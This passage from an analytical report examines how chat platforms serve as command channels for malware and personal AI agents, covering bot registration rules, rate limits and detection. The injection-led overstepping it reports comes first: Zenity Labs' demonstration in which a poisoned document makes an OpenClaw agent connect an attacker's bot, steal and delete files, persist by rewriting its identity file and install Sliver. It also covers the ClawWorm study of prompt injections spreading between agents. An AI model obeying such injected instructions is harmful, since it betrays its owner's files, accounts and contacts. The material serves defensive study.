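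In 2020, the group moved to Mattermost, open-source chat software similar to Slack, and ran it on its own server. In *Operation Earth Kitsune*, Gamazo Sanchez, Zahravi and colleagues think the attackers wanted the convenience of a chat API without the risk that a platform would cancel their tokens. Mattermost condemned the misuse and explained how to report it, but could not cancel the tokens itself because the attackers controlled the server.

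Closing three workspaces did not stop the group, but it probably made the group's work less convenient. The attackers now had to maintain a server, and a company could block that server without cutting its employees off from Slack.

Slack could act against SLUB because outsiders had identified the workspaces. Such cooperation is often slow. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Yao, Fuller and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for finding malware that uses web applications instead of the attackers' own servers. The tool identified 893 such programs among 10,000 samples. The paper concludes that delays between incident responders and the companies behind the applications allow this kind of malware to thrive. The researchers worked with the companies to take down 50% of the malicious content. A September 2023 release from Georgia Tech gives 79.8%, perhaps because removals continued after the paper.

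### The token inside the malware

Attackers who control malware through a chat platform can't easily hide their access token. The malware needs the token to collect its orders, so the token usually sits inside the program on every victim's computer, and an analyst who obtains a copy of the program can extract it. SLUB's developers split their two Slack tokens into pieces, but this didn't keep them secret. Trend Micro looked through the private channels and saw the attackers test their program on February 23 and 24.

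With the token, the platform can at least identify which bot or workspace to shut down. An analyst may also be able to use it to read the attackers' messages. Unit 42 used the tokens in the Android programs to request recent messages from the bots that still responded, and found orders from four Telegram accounts. They also recovered stolen material, including a picture of an operator testing the malware. Telegram keeps uncollected messages for only 24 hours, so an analyst who requests them later will find little this way.

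Slack and Discord can hold a much longer message history. In April 2026, ESET (2026), another security company, described a China-aligned group that it named GopherWhisper. The group sent commands to its malware through private Slack and Discord servers. ESET found several of the tokens and used them to extract thousands of messages. Most were sent between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. in China's time zone, which was one reason ESET linked the group to China. The operators had tested their malware on the same servers without clearing the logs, so ESET also found program code and details of the operators' own machines.

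GopherWhisper's reliance on commercial platforms helped defenders as well as the group itself, according to Help Net Security's *GopherWhisper APT group hides command and control traffic in Slack and Discord*, but the benefit to defenders came late. ESET discovered the group in January 2025, and Antoniuk's *China-linked hackers targeted Mongolian government using Slack, Discord for covert communications* reports that it had been active since at least November 2023. By the time of its discovery, the group had infected about a dozen computers at a Mongolian government institution, and ESET believes there were dozens of other victims.

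Closing the group's Slack and Discord accounts might not have freed those computers either if they also had another of the group's programs. One of these exchanged orders through draft emails in Microsoft Outlook, and another connected directly to the operators.

After the attackers moved to a private server, the platform could no longer close their account, but analysts could still read their messages. SLUB's Mattermost version still carried a token, and Trend Micro's researchers used the server's API to copy every post and screenshot, according to the company's summary of *Operation Earth Kitsune*. They also obtained a list of the server's 15 users.

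### A poisoned document that added a bot

An attacker can also give orders through a copy of OpenClaw that the victim installed. In February 2026, Zenity Labs demonstrated this in *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* with a hypothetical employee who runs OpenClaw on a work computer and has connected it to the employer's Slack and Google Workspace accounts.

The attacker first registers a Telegram bot and prepares a document that opens with ordinary business text but contains a prompt injection further down. When the agent reads the document as part of a task, it follows the injected instruction and changes its own settings, adding a Telegram connection that uses the attacker's bot token and putting the attacker's account on the allowlist. The bot then sends the attacker a message to confirm that the connection works.

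OpenClaw now treats the attacker like an approved sender, so its pairing codes offer no protection. The employer's Slack administrators can't see the new conversation, which runs directly between the computer and Telegram. The employee's own Slack connection can keep working as before, so there may be no obvious sign of the change.

Zenity Labs then used the bot to make the agent find files on the computer, send their contents to an outside server and delete the originals. Next, the agent created a scheduled task in Windows that ran every two minutes and rewrote SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's identity and forms part of every prompt. The new text was a command to fetch more instructions from a web address under the attacker's control. Finally, the agent downloaded and ran Sliver, a remote-control program with its own C2 channel.

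How much closing the bot helps depends on how far the attacker has got. If Telegram closed it straight after the agent added it, the attacker would lose control and have to get the agent to read another poisoned document. If Telegram closed it after the theft, the attacker would still have the copies and the victim would still have lost the originals. Once the scheduled task is in place, the agent continues to fetch instructions from the web address without Telegram. Sliver doesn't depend on Telegram or OpenClaw, so it could keep running even if the employee uninstalled the agent.

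Telegram would therefore have to act very early, when it would see little more than a new bot exchanging a few messages with one account. This looks much like an owner trying OpenClaw for the first time. The victim has a better chance of noticing, since OpenClaw's settings contain the extra connection and the attacker's token. An investigator who finds the token could report the bot to Telegram, as with ordinary malware, but would also have to clean the computer.

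Zenity Labs withheld the wording of its injection and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. The researchers saw no safeguard in OpenClaw to detect or block such text, and concluded that it relied mainly on the model to resist. The tests by Wang, Tu and colleagues showed that models differ a good deal in how often they resist injections.

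### Telling an agent from malware

The table compares a typical owner's agent with typical malware on a platform that can read messages. End-to-end encryption would hide the information in the rows on orders and replies from the platform.

| What the platform can observe | Owner's agent | Malware |
|---|---|---|
| Type of account | Bot or workplace app | Bot or workplace app; sometimes a Discord webhook for stolen data |
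| How it collects orders | Polls or keeps a connection open | The same |
| Computers that use one token | Usually one | Often many, though a targeted attack may involve only one |
| Accounts that give orders | The owner and perhaps a few others | The attacker and perhaps a few others |
| Wording of orders | Ordinary sentences | Usually short, fixed commands |
| First messages from the computer | A greeting or an answer to the owner | Often the computer's name and system details |
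| Later replies | Answers, status messages and requested files | Command results, screenshots and stolen files |
| Where the two sides connect from | Often the same home or country | Often different countries, unless one side hides its location |
| Whether the computer's owner agreed | Not visible | Not visible |

The clearest differences are the number of computers sharing one bot token, the wording of the commands, and the automatic report that malware often sends when it first runs. An attacker could avoid sharing a token by registering a separate bot for each victim, and could disguise the commands and the report with some extra programming. These signs would therefore work best against attackers who are careless or reuse old malware.

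A hijacked agent like the one in Zenity Labs' demonstration lacks most of these signs from the start. The software is a genuine copy of OpenClaw, only one computer uses the token, and the attacker writes in ordinary sentences. Telegram might notice that the computer and the person giving it orders are in different countries, but the same is true when an owner travels or runs the agent on a rented server abroad.

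## Who may run a bot, and under what rules

Telegram can hardly tell an owner's agent from a hijacked one once both are running. When someone first registers a bot, however, a platform can ask who they are and what the bot will do. Most platforms ask very little at that point. They reserve identity checks and reviews for bots that reach many people, whereas a personal agent usually has only one user.

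### Creating a bot

A bot's creator gives BotFather a display name and a username ending in "bot" and receives a token, according to Telegram's guide to bot features. The creator needs a Telegram account, but BotFather doesn't ask for an identity document or a description of the machine behind the bot. Telegram hosts more than 10 million bots, according to Telegram's *Bots*, so asking every creator for these details would be a large undertaking.

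On Discord, a developer creates an "application" in an online portal and attaches a bot to it. Discord's *Developer Terms of Service* (2024) require developers to give accurate information and not disguise who they are. Discord may ask for identification at any time, but it routinely checks identity only once a bot has been added to many servers.

Slack and Microsoft Teams leave most of the decision to the employer. A member of a Slack workspace can build an app for it unless its administrators require approval. Slack's *API terms update* (2025) emphasises that the company's distribution rules cover only apps distributed outside the organisation, so they don't apply to an internal app that connects an employee's laptop to Slack. In Teams, a developer registers the bot with Microsoft, and the company's administrators decide whether staff may upload custom apps.

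An administrator may know that a particular laptop holds customer records, something Slack and Microsoft would not know. But the administrator's approval is an independent check only if someone else is running the bot. Anyone who opens a free Slack workspace becomes its administrator and can approve their own app, as the attackers behind SLUB presumably did.

### When review begins

A Discord app must pass verification to grow past 100 servers. The checklist in Discord's *Getting Your App Verified* includes an identity check, in which the payments company Stripe verifies the owner of the development team. According to Discord's developer support site, Discord no longer accepts identity documents from people under 16, so a younger developer needs help from a parent or guardian.

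Discord reviews access to messages separately. By default, it withholds message content, member lists and members' online status from apps. It calls the settings that release this data "privileged intents". Until June 2026, developers could switch them on without review if their app was in fewer than 100 servers. Since June 10, the limit has been 10,000 people across all the app's servers, according to Discord's *Getting Started with Privileged Intent Review*. A bot in 50 large servers might now need a review that a bot in 200 small servers does not.

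Above that limit, the developer must explain why the app needs each kind of data and apply again every year. The app keeps working during the review. A developer who doesn't apply within 90 days of Discord's notice loses access to the data but keeps the bot.

Discord's *Updated Requirements to How Apps Access Data in Servers* explains that, under the old rule, an app in one very large community could read that community's data without regular review. Counting people solves that problem better than counting servers. The yearly renewal also makes sense, since an app can change substantially after its first review.

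A private agent is unlikely to meet either test. According to Discord's *You Might Not Need a Privileged Intent*, a bot without the message-content permission still receives the full text of private messages sent to it and of messages that mention it. An owner who gives orders by private message could therefore run an agent without ever requesting the permission.

Slack's review depends on how a developer distributes an app. Slack's *API Terms of Service updates* (2025) make the Slack Marketplace the only proper channel for distributing apps commercially. Slack's *Developer policy* forbids developers to list one version of an app in the Marketplace while offering the same customers an unlisted version that breaks Slack's rules. Microsoft similarly checks apps before offering them in the public Teams store, but doesn't check the custom apps companies build for themselves.

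Telegram's guides to creating bots describe no general review that begins at a certain audience size.

### What a badge certifies

Telegram gives its check mark to the official bots, channels and groups of organisations and public figures. Its *Page Verification Guidelines* generally require verified accounts on at least two other platforms, such as YouTube and TikTok, and two press articles that mention the applicant. An undisputed Wikipedia page can replace one missing item. The mark certifies that the bot belongs to the organisation or person it claims to represent. Telegram states that the mark is not an endorsement, and it gives the bot no extra abilities.

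An individual's agent would not qualify for this mark, and has little use for it because its only user already knows whose bot it is.

Telegram also lets approved outside services attach their own icons to accounts and chats, with an explanation in the profile. An icon's reliability depends on the checks made by the service that issued it.

Discord's verification links an app to a person whose identity Stripe has confirmed. Discord's description of the process doesn't mention inspecting the computer that runs the app. Microsoft's "publisher verified" badge likewise confirms who published an app but doesn't certify that the app is secure.

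These badges help people avoid impostors. If a stranger copies a well-known bot's name and picture, the missing check mark may reveal the copy. The badges don't protect against prompt injection, because an agent with a verified owner can follow malicious instructions in a document as readily as any other agent.

### Connectors for a single owner

On March 22, 2026, Tencent released ClawBot, an official plugin that connects its Chinese messaging app, WeChat, to the personal AI agent OpenClaw. ClawBot appears as a contact in WeChat, which has over 1 billion monthly users, according to DealStreetAsia's *Tencent integrates OpenClaw AI agent with WeChat*. Users connect it by scanning a QR code or copying a command. TechNode's *Tencent's WeChat launches ClawBot plugin supporting OpenClaw AI framework and multi-modal interactions* (2026) reports that Tencent introduced it gradually and for individual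 users only.

According to GMT8 Press, WeChat describes ClawBot as "a private messaging channel between you and your OpenClaw". Users cannot add someone else's ClawBot as a contact, and at launch it could not join groups. WeChat therefore keeps strangers' messages away from the agent, whereas Telegram normally delivers them and relies on the gateway to reject them.

The plugin also probably lets Tencent see which accounts have connected an agent, because agents have their own way to connect to WeChat. Telegram can't learn this from a bot's registration. *Tencent Did Not Open WeChat* (2026) examines the plugin's code and concludes that logins, messages and file transfers all depend on Tencent's servers. The home computer polls these servers much as it would poll Telegram's. Tencent still can't tell from the connection what the agent may do on the computer.

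Telegram already offers the barrier suggested earlier, under which a bot receives messages only from accounts its owner has named, but the documentation describes this option only for "managed bots", which a user creates through another bot, the manager. According to Telegram's *Managed bots*, the manager can restrict a managed bot to its owner and up to ten other accounts.

A drawback of this arrangement is that the manager can obtain the managed bot's token. Owners can avoid trusting anyone else by creating their own manager, but this takes extra work. Telegram also promotes managers as a way for users to "spin up their own personal AI agents" through someone else's bot. A company that ran a manager for thousands of customers could hold a token for each one, and anyone who broke into its systems could collect the commands those customers send to their bots.

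BotFather has a setting that keeps ordinary bots out of groups. Telegram requires every bot to be able to handle private messages, so in private chats the owner still depends on the agent's own allowlist.

### What the developer terms say about agents

Telegram welcomes AI agents in general. Its guide suggests research assistants, helpers for group chats, teams of bots that delegate work to each other, and "secretaries" that process business messages. Telegram leaves the choice of model and the bot's logic to the developer. None of the suggested uses involves running commands on the user's own computer.

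The operating rules in Telegram's bot developer terms, as they stood in April 2026, don't mention remote control of a computer. Discord's Developer Policy (2024) doesn't mention it either, and has no rule specifically for AI agents. Owners have to work out whether they may connect an agent with shell access from general clauses on malware, security and data.

Telegram forbids bots from distributing malware or being part of it, which covers the bots that Iranian hackers used to spy on dissidents, but an agent that its owner installed deliberately is not malware in the usual sense. Discord's main malware clause is narrower. It forbids developers from introducing harmful software to Discord's own services, so a program that harms only the victim's computer might fall outside it. But Discord separately bans dangerous or illegal activity, and any use of its API that creates a security vulnerability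 for users or third parties.

Telegram's security clauses apply more clearly to careless owners. Telegram requires developers to run bots in a "reasonably secure environment" and to vet the libraries and tools they use. Someone who runs OpenClaw without a sandbox and lets any Telegram account give it commands would have trouble arguing that they had complied. Telegram also treats anything done with a bot's token as the developer's act, even if someone stole the token.

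Another Telegram rule requires bots to behave in a "reasonably predictable manner". It mainly concerns privileges within Telegram, such as the power to moderate a group, which a bot may use only for the purpose they were granted for. The rule is harder to follow when a language model controls the bot. If a prompt injection led the bot to delete a group's messages, it would break the rule even though the owner meant no harm.

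Discord's Developer Policy forbids developers from sending financial, health or other legally sensitive information to Discord, with narrow exceptions. Ordinary users of an agent could break this rule by accident. If the owner who wanted an invoice had asked the agent to post it in a Discord chat, the agent might have put the owner in breach by obeying.

The three larger bot platforms all restrict the use of their data for training AI. Slack (2024) made explicit that developers may not use its data to train a large language model, and Discord forbids training on message content without its permission. Telegram has a broader ban, added on February 3, that also covers the "deployment" of AI (Duong, 2026, *Telegram prohibits collecting data for AI use*).

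Taken alone, that word could rule out every agent that sends a Telegram message to a language model, including those that Telegram's own guide encourages. But Telegram's *Terms of Service for Content Licensing* allows access to data that a legitimate bot needs to operate, and allows exceptions where all the relevant users consent. The clause poses little risk to an owner who chats alone with a bot. In a group, an agent may send other members' messages to a model provider, and it is less clear whether the owner needs each member's consent.

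Under Discord's sharing rules, a developer can pass data to a company that provides a service to the app, or to a third party if the user expressly asks for it. A model provider would probably fit one of these descriptions.

Both companies can act against a bot even though their rules don't mention remote control. Telegram can close a bot if it decides, at its sole discretion, that the bot has broken the rules. Discord can monitor how developers use its API, question them about a bot and require a review, even for a bot with one user. But either company has to learn that an unsafe agent exists before it can use these powers against it.

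### Ordinary accounts run by software

WhatsApp, Signal and Apple have no equivalent of Telegram's BotFather for registering a personal agent. WhatsApp and Apple have official interfaces for businesses, but in January 2026 WhatsApp barred general-purpose AI assistants from its business interface. Competition authorities have challenged the ban. People who want a personal agent on these services generally run it on an ordinary account.

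WhatsApp prohibits unofficial clients and bans accounts that use them. Signal's terms forbid unauthorised use of the service and the automated creation of accounts, and Signal offers no bot registration that would authorise an agent's use. On iMessage, the agent works through the owner's Mac. OpenClaw's documentation explains how to enable a "private API" for iMessage, a term that usually means functions a company has not opened to outside developers.

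Discord bans automating ordinary accounts ("self-bots") and may close an account if it detects this, according to its support site. This ban is easier to justify than WhatsApp's, because anyone can create an official Discord bot instead.

Telegram is the most permissive. It lets outside developers build complete clients if they each obtain an identifier linked to a phone number. Its terms forbid a client to act for a user without the user's knowledge and consent, and give a developer who breaks the rules 10 days to fix the problem. An agent that logs in through such a client can do whatever its owner can do in the app, including read old chats, which makes it considerably more powerful than a bot. Telegram may also watch it more closely. The documentation of gotd, an open-source library for building Telegram clients, warns that Telegram automatically puts accounts that log in through unofficial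 clients under observation.

Under these rules an owner risks a ban, but the rules don't show how often platforms ban accounts because of an agent. An agent that talks only to its owner is probably hard to detect, because it sends few messages and none to people who might report it as spam. The risk of a ban is greater if the agent answers the owner's contacts.

A ban on unofficial clients can also make it harder for a platform to know which accounts are automated. Discord's ban steers owners towards bot accounts, which are labelled. WhatsApp offers no permitted alternative for personal use, so an owner who runs an agent anyway has a reason to make it look like a human user.

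### One user and full access to one computer

Suppose an owner connects an agent to a single private chat and gives it unrestricted access to a computer that holds saved passwords, tax records and a work email account. Only the owner may give it orders. The table shows the checks that would apply to the agent.

| Platform | How the owner connects the agent | What the owner must prove | Who reviews the agent |
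|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | Creates a bot through BotFather | Control of a Telegram account | Nobody |
| Discord | Creates an app and adds it to a private server | Nothing beyond giving accurate details | Nobody, unless Discord asks |
| Slack | Builds an internal app | Membership of the workspace | The workspace's administrators, if they require approval |
| Microsoft Teams | Registers a bot and uploads a custom app | A work account with permission to do so | The employer's administrators |
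| WhatsApp | Links an unofficial client to a personal account | Control of the phone number | Nobody, but the client breaks the rules |
| Signal | Links a command-line program to an account | Control of the account | Nobody |
| Apple Messages | Gives the agent access to Messages on a Mac | Control of the Apple account | Nobody |
| WeChat | Scans a QR code through ClawBot | Control of the WeChat account | No individual review reported |

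The developer of a Discord bot that runs a word game and responds only to its own commands must prove their identity to Stripe once the bot passes 100 servers. The developer of a bot that scans messages for phishing links must justify its access every year once it reaches 10,000 people. An agent that holds its owner's passwords stays below both thresholds, although a single bad command could do its owner more harm than either of the other bots is likely to do to any one user.

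Discord designed its thresholds to protect people in servers, many of whom never chose to install a particular app. Audience size is a sensible measure for that purpose, since a bot that can read a million people's conversations deserves more scrutiny than one that can read only its developer's messages. The measure fails for agents because much of the danger lies in files and accounts outside Discord. Some of those files may concern people who aren't counted as users of the bot, such as the owner's clients.

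Discord's review can miss widely used agent software when each user registers a separate bot. The developer of one bot shared by 10,000 people would need approval to keep reading general messages in servers. If those people each registered their own bot to run the same agent software, every bot would have one user and none would need a review. A flaw in the software, like the one that let strangers pass OpenClaw's allowlist by copying a name, could still expose all 10,000 computers at once.

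Bots with few users also suit attackers. A rule that applied only to bots with many users would not have covered the bot that Zenity Labs used to take over an agent, and it would miss malware whose author registers a separate bot for each victim.

Platforms measure audience anyway because they can observe it. Discord can count the people in a server, but it cannot see whether a bot runs in a sandbox or has access to someone's tax records. It could ask, and its terms would oblige the developer to answer truthfully, but an attacker would lie and a careless owner might not know. Even a correct answer could be out of date minutes later if the owner installs a new skill. Reviewing every private bot would therefore be expensive and might catch few dangerous ones, which is a problem for any new registration duty.

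Permissions within the chat platform are easier to check, but researchers have found weaknesses there too. In *Exploring the Security and Privacy Risks of Chatbots in Messaging Services*, Edu, Mulligan and colleagues (2022) studied bots in a leading Discord directory and found that 55% requested the "administrator" permission, which gives a bot sweeping powers over a server. Of the bots that requested permissions, only 4.35% provided a privacy policy. The study measured the permissions developers requested, so it doesn't show that most of these bots misused their powers.

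In the same year, Chen, Gao and colleagues examined Slack and Teams in *Experimental Security Analysis of the App Model in Business Collaboration Platforms*. Some of their test apps could read users' messages without permission, and others could merge code into a software project without the user's approval. In the code attack, an app used its access to the chat to reach a second service that trusted messages from the chat. An agent connected to a work chat has similar access, and it also controls a computer.

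Discord has tightened its data rules since then, most recently with the 10,000-user threshold and yearly renewal. According to Discord's *A Note to App Developers*, the June changes don't affect apps below that size. The privileged intents also cover only messages, member lists and online status, so reviewing them would not by itself reduce the number of bots with administrator powers. A stricter permission system could stop a bot from deleting a channel but not from deleting files on a laptop, because the laptop's owner grants that access.

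## Rate limits and what they can stop

A platform that can't see what a bot does on its owner's computer can still limit how often the bot uses its service. Telegram, Discord, Slack and WhatsApp all set rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can make in a given time. They apply to private bots with one user as well as public ones. Discord's *Rate Limits* gives their purpose as preventing "spam, abuse, and service overload". Taking over someone's computer may require far fewer messages than spam does, so rate limits may not stop it.

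### The token bucket

The token-bucket algorithm is a common way to enforce a rate limit. It models the limit as a bucket that holds at most B tokens and gains r tokens per second until it is full. Each request uses up one token, and the platform refuses any request that arrives when the bucket is empty. These tokens are unrelated to the bot token that proves a bot's identity.

If the bucket held u units after the last request, then t seconds later it holds:

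min(B, u + r × t)

The capacity B sets the largest possible burst, and the refill rate r sets the long-run average. In any period of T seconds, an account can make at most B + r × T requests.

Suppose B is 5 and r is 0.5, so the bucket gains one unit every two seconds, and the bucket starts full.

| Time | Units available | Requests made | Allowed | Refused | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
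| 0 seconds | 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 seconds | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 20 seconds | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

In the 14 seconds before the last row, the bucket would have gained seven units, but it can't hold more than five. Over the first minute, the account could make at most 5 + 0.5 × 60 = 35 requests.

When Slack or Discord refuses a request because a program has hit a rate limit, the response includes how many seconds to wait. A well-written bot waits and tries again, so the limit usually delays a message without cancelling it.

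WhatsApp limits businesses' messages with a variant of the token bucket. According to Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform*, a business can send the same person one message every six seconds, or up to 45 in a burst by borrowing from its later allowance. After a burst of 20, it must wait about two minutes (20 × 6 seconds) before messaging that person again. A plain token bucket with room for 45 would let it send another 25 immediately.

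### What the platforms publish

Discord counts many of its limits separately for each channel, so a bot that has used up its allowance in one channel can continue in another. Slack's *Rate limits* advises developers to plan for one request per second but doesn't specify how large a burst Slack will accept. Meta's *Throughput* describes a cap on the total messages a WhatsApp business phone number sends and receives, and its *Messaging Limits* describes another on how many different people a business can message in 24 hours if they haven't recently written to it. The file sizes for WhatsApp come from Meta's *Media*, and those for Discord come from its guide to attachments.

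| Account | Messages | File size | Reading past messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram bot | About 1 per second in one chat; 20 per minute in a group; about 30 per second in bulk, or 1,000 for large bots that pay | 50 MB to send, 20 MB to receive | Uncollected messages, up to 100 per request |
| Discord bot | 50 requests of all kinds per second, with further limits that vary | 20 MB for users without a paid plan | Counts towards the same 50 requests |
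| Slack app | 1 per second per channel, with short bursts, plus a workspace-wide limit | None listed with the rate limits | Internal apps: 50 or more requests per minute, up to 1,000 messages each |
| WhatsApp business number | 1 every 6 seconds to one person; 80 per second in total, or 1,000 after an upgrade; 250 new people per day at first | 100 MB for documents, 16 MB for audio and video, 5 MB for images | Messages arrive by webhook as people send them |

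The WhatsApp figures apply to its business interface, not to an agent on an unofficial client. An owner can also loosen Telegram's file limits by running its open-source bot API server on their own machine. The bot can then send files of up to 2,000 MB and receive files of any size.

Slack has a much lower limit on reading history for some apps. Under Slack's *Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps* (2025), commercial apps distributed outside the Slack Marketplace can make only one request per minute for a channel's history or a thread's replies, and each request returns at most 15 messages. Slack said it wanted to prevent unvetted apps from extracting conversations in bulk, a risk it linked to more powerful AI systems. It may also have had a commercial motive, since it was offering selected partners its own search interface as an alternative to bulk downloads.

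An app under Slack's new limit would need more than four and a half days to read 100,000 messages, while an internal app could do it in two minutes. But an employee's OpenClaw agent normally connects as an internal app, so a stranger who hijacked it could copy the employee's channels at the higher speed. The limit also applies only to new installations. Slack had planned to extend it to existing ones in March 2026 but dropped the plan.

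### One message can be enough

On a Mac or Linux computer, the usual command for deleting everything in a user's home folder is eight characters long. A stranger who controls an agent could send that command, or the same request in plain English, in a single message. The message would use one unit, and any bucket that lets the owner send an order must contain at least one. Even a limit of one order per hour, which would make the agent almost useless to its owner, would let the attacker's first order through.

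Telegram's published bot limits restrict what a bot sends. They don't cover an order sent to an agent, because it comes from a person's account. They also don't cover the commands the agent then runs on the computer, which can number in the hundreds for a single order.

Rate limits could do more against a stranger who is still trying to get in. If each prompt injection has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker needs about 140 attempts for an even chance that at least one works. At one message per second, sending them would take less than two and a half minutes. If the platform let each unknown account send a bot only ten messages a day, the same attempts would take two weeks. An attacker with ten accounts could cut this to about a day and a half, so such a limit would work best where accounts are hard to obtain.

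### Mass contact and large files

Platforms' published limits differ enormously in how quickly they would let an attacker message many people. Discord's *My Bot Is Being Rate Limited* explains how a bot can welcome 200 new members in about five seconds without exceeding the overall limit of 50 requests per second. At that limit, a bot could message 100,000 people in a little over half an hour if no other limit slowed it down. A new business on WhatsApp, limited to 250 people per day, would need 400 days to reach as many.

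WhatsApp's limit is much stronger because it counts people, and because all of a business's phone numbers share it. A business can raise its limit to 2,000 by verifying its identity, which would reduce the 400 days to 50. After that, the limit rises automatically, up to unlimited, if the business sends high-quality messages and uses at least half of its current allowance within a week. An attacker with a convincing business could therefore get around the limit eventually.

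Telegram's bulk limit applies to messages sent to a bot's existing users. A hijacked personal bot has only one or a few users, so it would reach other people more easily through its groups. Such a bot can't use the paid rate of 1,000 messages per second, because Telegram requires at least 100,000 monthly users for that rate.

Limits on file size do little to prevent theft, since an attacker can split a large file into pieces. Suppose a hijacked agent has to send 100 GB through a private Telegram chat. Split into 50 MB pieces, that is 2,000 files, which would take about 33 minutes to send at one per second. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second would need about 11 hours, so the connection would slow the attacker far more than Telegram's limits would.

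A cap on total data would have more effect. At 1 GB per day, the same theft would take 100 days, though the cap would also inconvenience owners who use their agents to fetch videos or backups. The cap would do little to protect the most sensitive files, which are often small; a list of saved passwords may fit in one message. A thief could also have the agent upload the files elsewhere, as Zenity Labs did, and use the chat only to send the instruction.

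### A worm that spreads between agents

A worm is malicious code that copies itself from one computer to the next. *ClawWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, March 2026) showed that a prompt injection can spread between OpenClaw agents in the same way.

An infected agent posts a message in a group chat that looks like a routine configuration update. Another agent in the group reads it and, if persuaded, copies the instructions into a file that it loads whenever it starts. After a restart, the second agent carries out the attacker's task. When it meets a new agent in a chat, it passes the instructions on without further help from the attacker.

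The researchers ran several copies of OpenClaw on one physical machine, with default settings and the Minimax M2.5 model. The agents exchanged messages through a simulated group chat. The researchers used a script to infect the first agent, then let the agents interact on their own. They tested three ways of passing on the instructions (a web link, an installable skill and plain text in the chat) with three tasks for the infected agent. They ran 20 trials of each of the nine combinations, 180 in total.

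A trial counted as a success only if the instructions stayed in the victim's start-up file, the task ran after a restart, and the victim tried to infect a newcomer. Overall, 85% of trials succeeded. The success rate was 95% for skills and 80% each for links and plain text. The victim tried to pass on the instructions in all 166 trials in which it saved them.

In a separate test of plain text, three of five chains of infection reached the maximum of five agents. The other two stopped after two and three agents, apparently because each model reworded the message and made it less persuasive. Links and skills don't have this problem, since their content stays the same however many agents pass them on.

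The 85% success rate is probably too high for real chats. Although the paper describes an infection that begins with one message, each trial allowed up to three attempts of four turns each. The test program also delivered messages through OpenClaw's command line, so the results probably don't reflect the gateway's sender checks or its default rules for groups. Real groups contain people who might notice a strange request. When Zhang and colleagues later tested more models, the overall success rate fell to 63%.

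### When a limit stops the spread

Whether a worm grows or dies out depends on how many new infections each infected agent causes on average. If each message goes to one recipient, this number, R, is:

R = messages sent before clean-up × share of recipients running a vulnerable agent × chance of success

If R is above one, each round of infections is larger than the last until the worm starts to run out of new victims. If R is below one, the worm dies out. For example, an R of 0.85 would lead to an average of fewer than seven infections in total, including the first.

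Suppose 1% of recipients run a vulnerable agent and a malicious message infects such an agent 85% of the time. Each message then causes 0.0085 new infections on average, so R stays below one only if an infected agent sends no more than 117 messages before someone cleans it up. At Discord's overall limit of 50 requests per second, an agent could send more than 117 messages in under three seconds. No owner could react in time, so the limit would have to be much lower.

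Under a token-bucket limit with a capacity of 10 and a refill of 50 messages per day, an agent could send at most 110 messages in two days. If owners clean up infected agents within two days, R is about 0.94 and the worm dies out. If they take three days, an agent can send 160 messages, R rises to 1.36 and the worm spreads. This limit therefore works only if owners clean up fast enough. The limit also has to be lower where more of the recipients are vulnerable. In a community where half the members run vulnerable agents, even three messages from each infected agent would be enough for the worm to spread.

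This kind of limit fails in a group chat because one message can reach every agent in the group, so the formula must also include the number of recipients per message. Suppose a group has 200 members, 5% of whom run a vulnerable agent. With an 85% chance of success, a single message would cause 200 × 0.05 × 0.85 = 8.5 infections on average. That chance would have to fall below 10% to stop the worm from growing with one message per agent. Telegram's limit of 20 messages per minute in a group would not help, because the attacker needs only one, although the worm could spread beyond that group only through agents that also belong to others.

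A platform could count recipients, so that one post to this group would count as 200 toward the limit. That would stop the worm, but also a harmless bot posting a reminder there. Telegram's barrier is more precise. At the time of the study, its bots could not see each other's messages. Telegram changed this in May, according to its *Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*, but kept some restrictions.

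Under the rules in Telegram's *Bot-to-bot communication*, a bot receives everything that other bots post in a group only if its owner has turned on a special mode and either made it a group administrator or switched off its privacy mode. Otherwise, another bot has to address it with a command or reply to it directly. With privacy mode on, which is the default, each such message reaches only one bot. An infected agent would then have to message each target separately, so a limit on messages would again restrict how quickly it could reach them. However, owners who want their agents to follow a whole conversation have a reason to change these settings.

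Zhang and colleagues' own simulation also suggests that the number of contacts matters. They modelled 40,000 agents, assuming that owners could clean up infected agents but that these could be reinfected. Even with aggressive clean-up, the worm persisted when each agent had two or more contacts. It died out when each had only one.

The agent's software can reduce the share of vulnerable recipients, which helps against group messages too. In the researchers' tests, OpenClaw's sandbox prevented every infection by keeping the agent from changing its real start-up file. Blocking shell commands stopped the attacker's tasks, but infected agents still passed the worm on. Of 50 user backups and active configurations found on GitHub, none had the sandbox turned on. Little would have stopped the worm from spreading among these users, though people who publish their settings may not be typical.

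## Detecting abuse, with and without message content

A platform can enforce a rate limit without knowing what any bot is for. But to close a malicious bot and leave the others running, it needs evidence about that bot. The evidence can come from the messages, if the platform can read them, or from the account's behavior.

### Which chats the platform can read

End-to-end encryption keeps message text from the platform. It also keeps the text from anyone who hacks the servers or subpoenas the company, as Cryptography Engineering's *telegram is not really an encrypted messaging app* (2024) explains.

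Of Telegram's chats, only "secret chats" are end-to-end encrypted. Telegram's *End-to-End Encryption, Secret Chats* describes them as one-on-one chats with a key that only the participants hold. A user has to start each one manually, and bots can't take part. For stored messages in ordinary private and group chats, which Telegram calls cloud chats, it splits the keys and keeps the parts in different jurisdictions. This makes it harder for any single government to obtain the messages, but Telegram's own software can still read them.

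A clause in Telegram's privacy policy, as it stood in August 2026, lets Telegram analyse cloud chats with automated algorithms "to stop spam and phishing" (ConductAtlas, *telegram privacy policy*). The clause doesn't mention malware or commands to computers. Telegram's moderators proactively monitor the public parts of the platform, according to its entry in Better Internet for Kids' *About our SID activities*. An owner's chat with a bot is private, so a moderator would probably look at it only after a report or an automated alarm.

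Discord's servers can read text too, since they couldn't otherwise pick out the messages that mention a bot. Slack returns old messages in readable form to any app with a suitable token, which is how ESET read the GopherWhisper hackers' commands.

Whether Meta can read a WhatsApp message depends on the type of account. Personal chats use end-to-end encryption. On the business interface, Meta's servers send each message to the business by webhook as readable text, so the encryption from the customer's phone ends at Meta. Signal says in its terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, that it can't decrypt messages and only queues them for offline devices.

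| Chat | Can the operator read the text? | Where the text first becomes readable after it leaves the phone |
|---|---|---|
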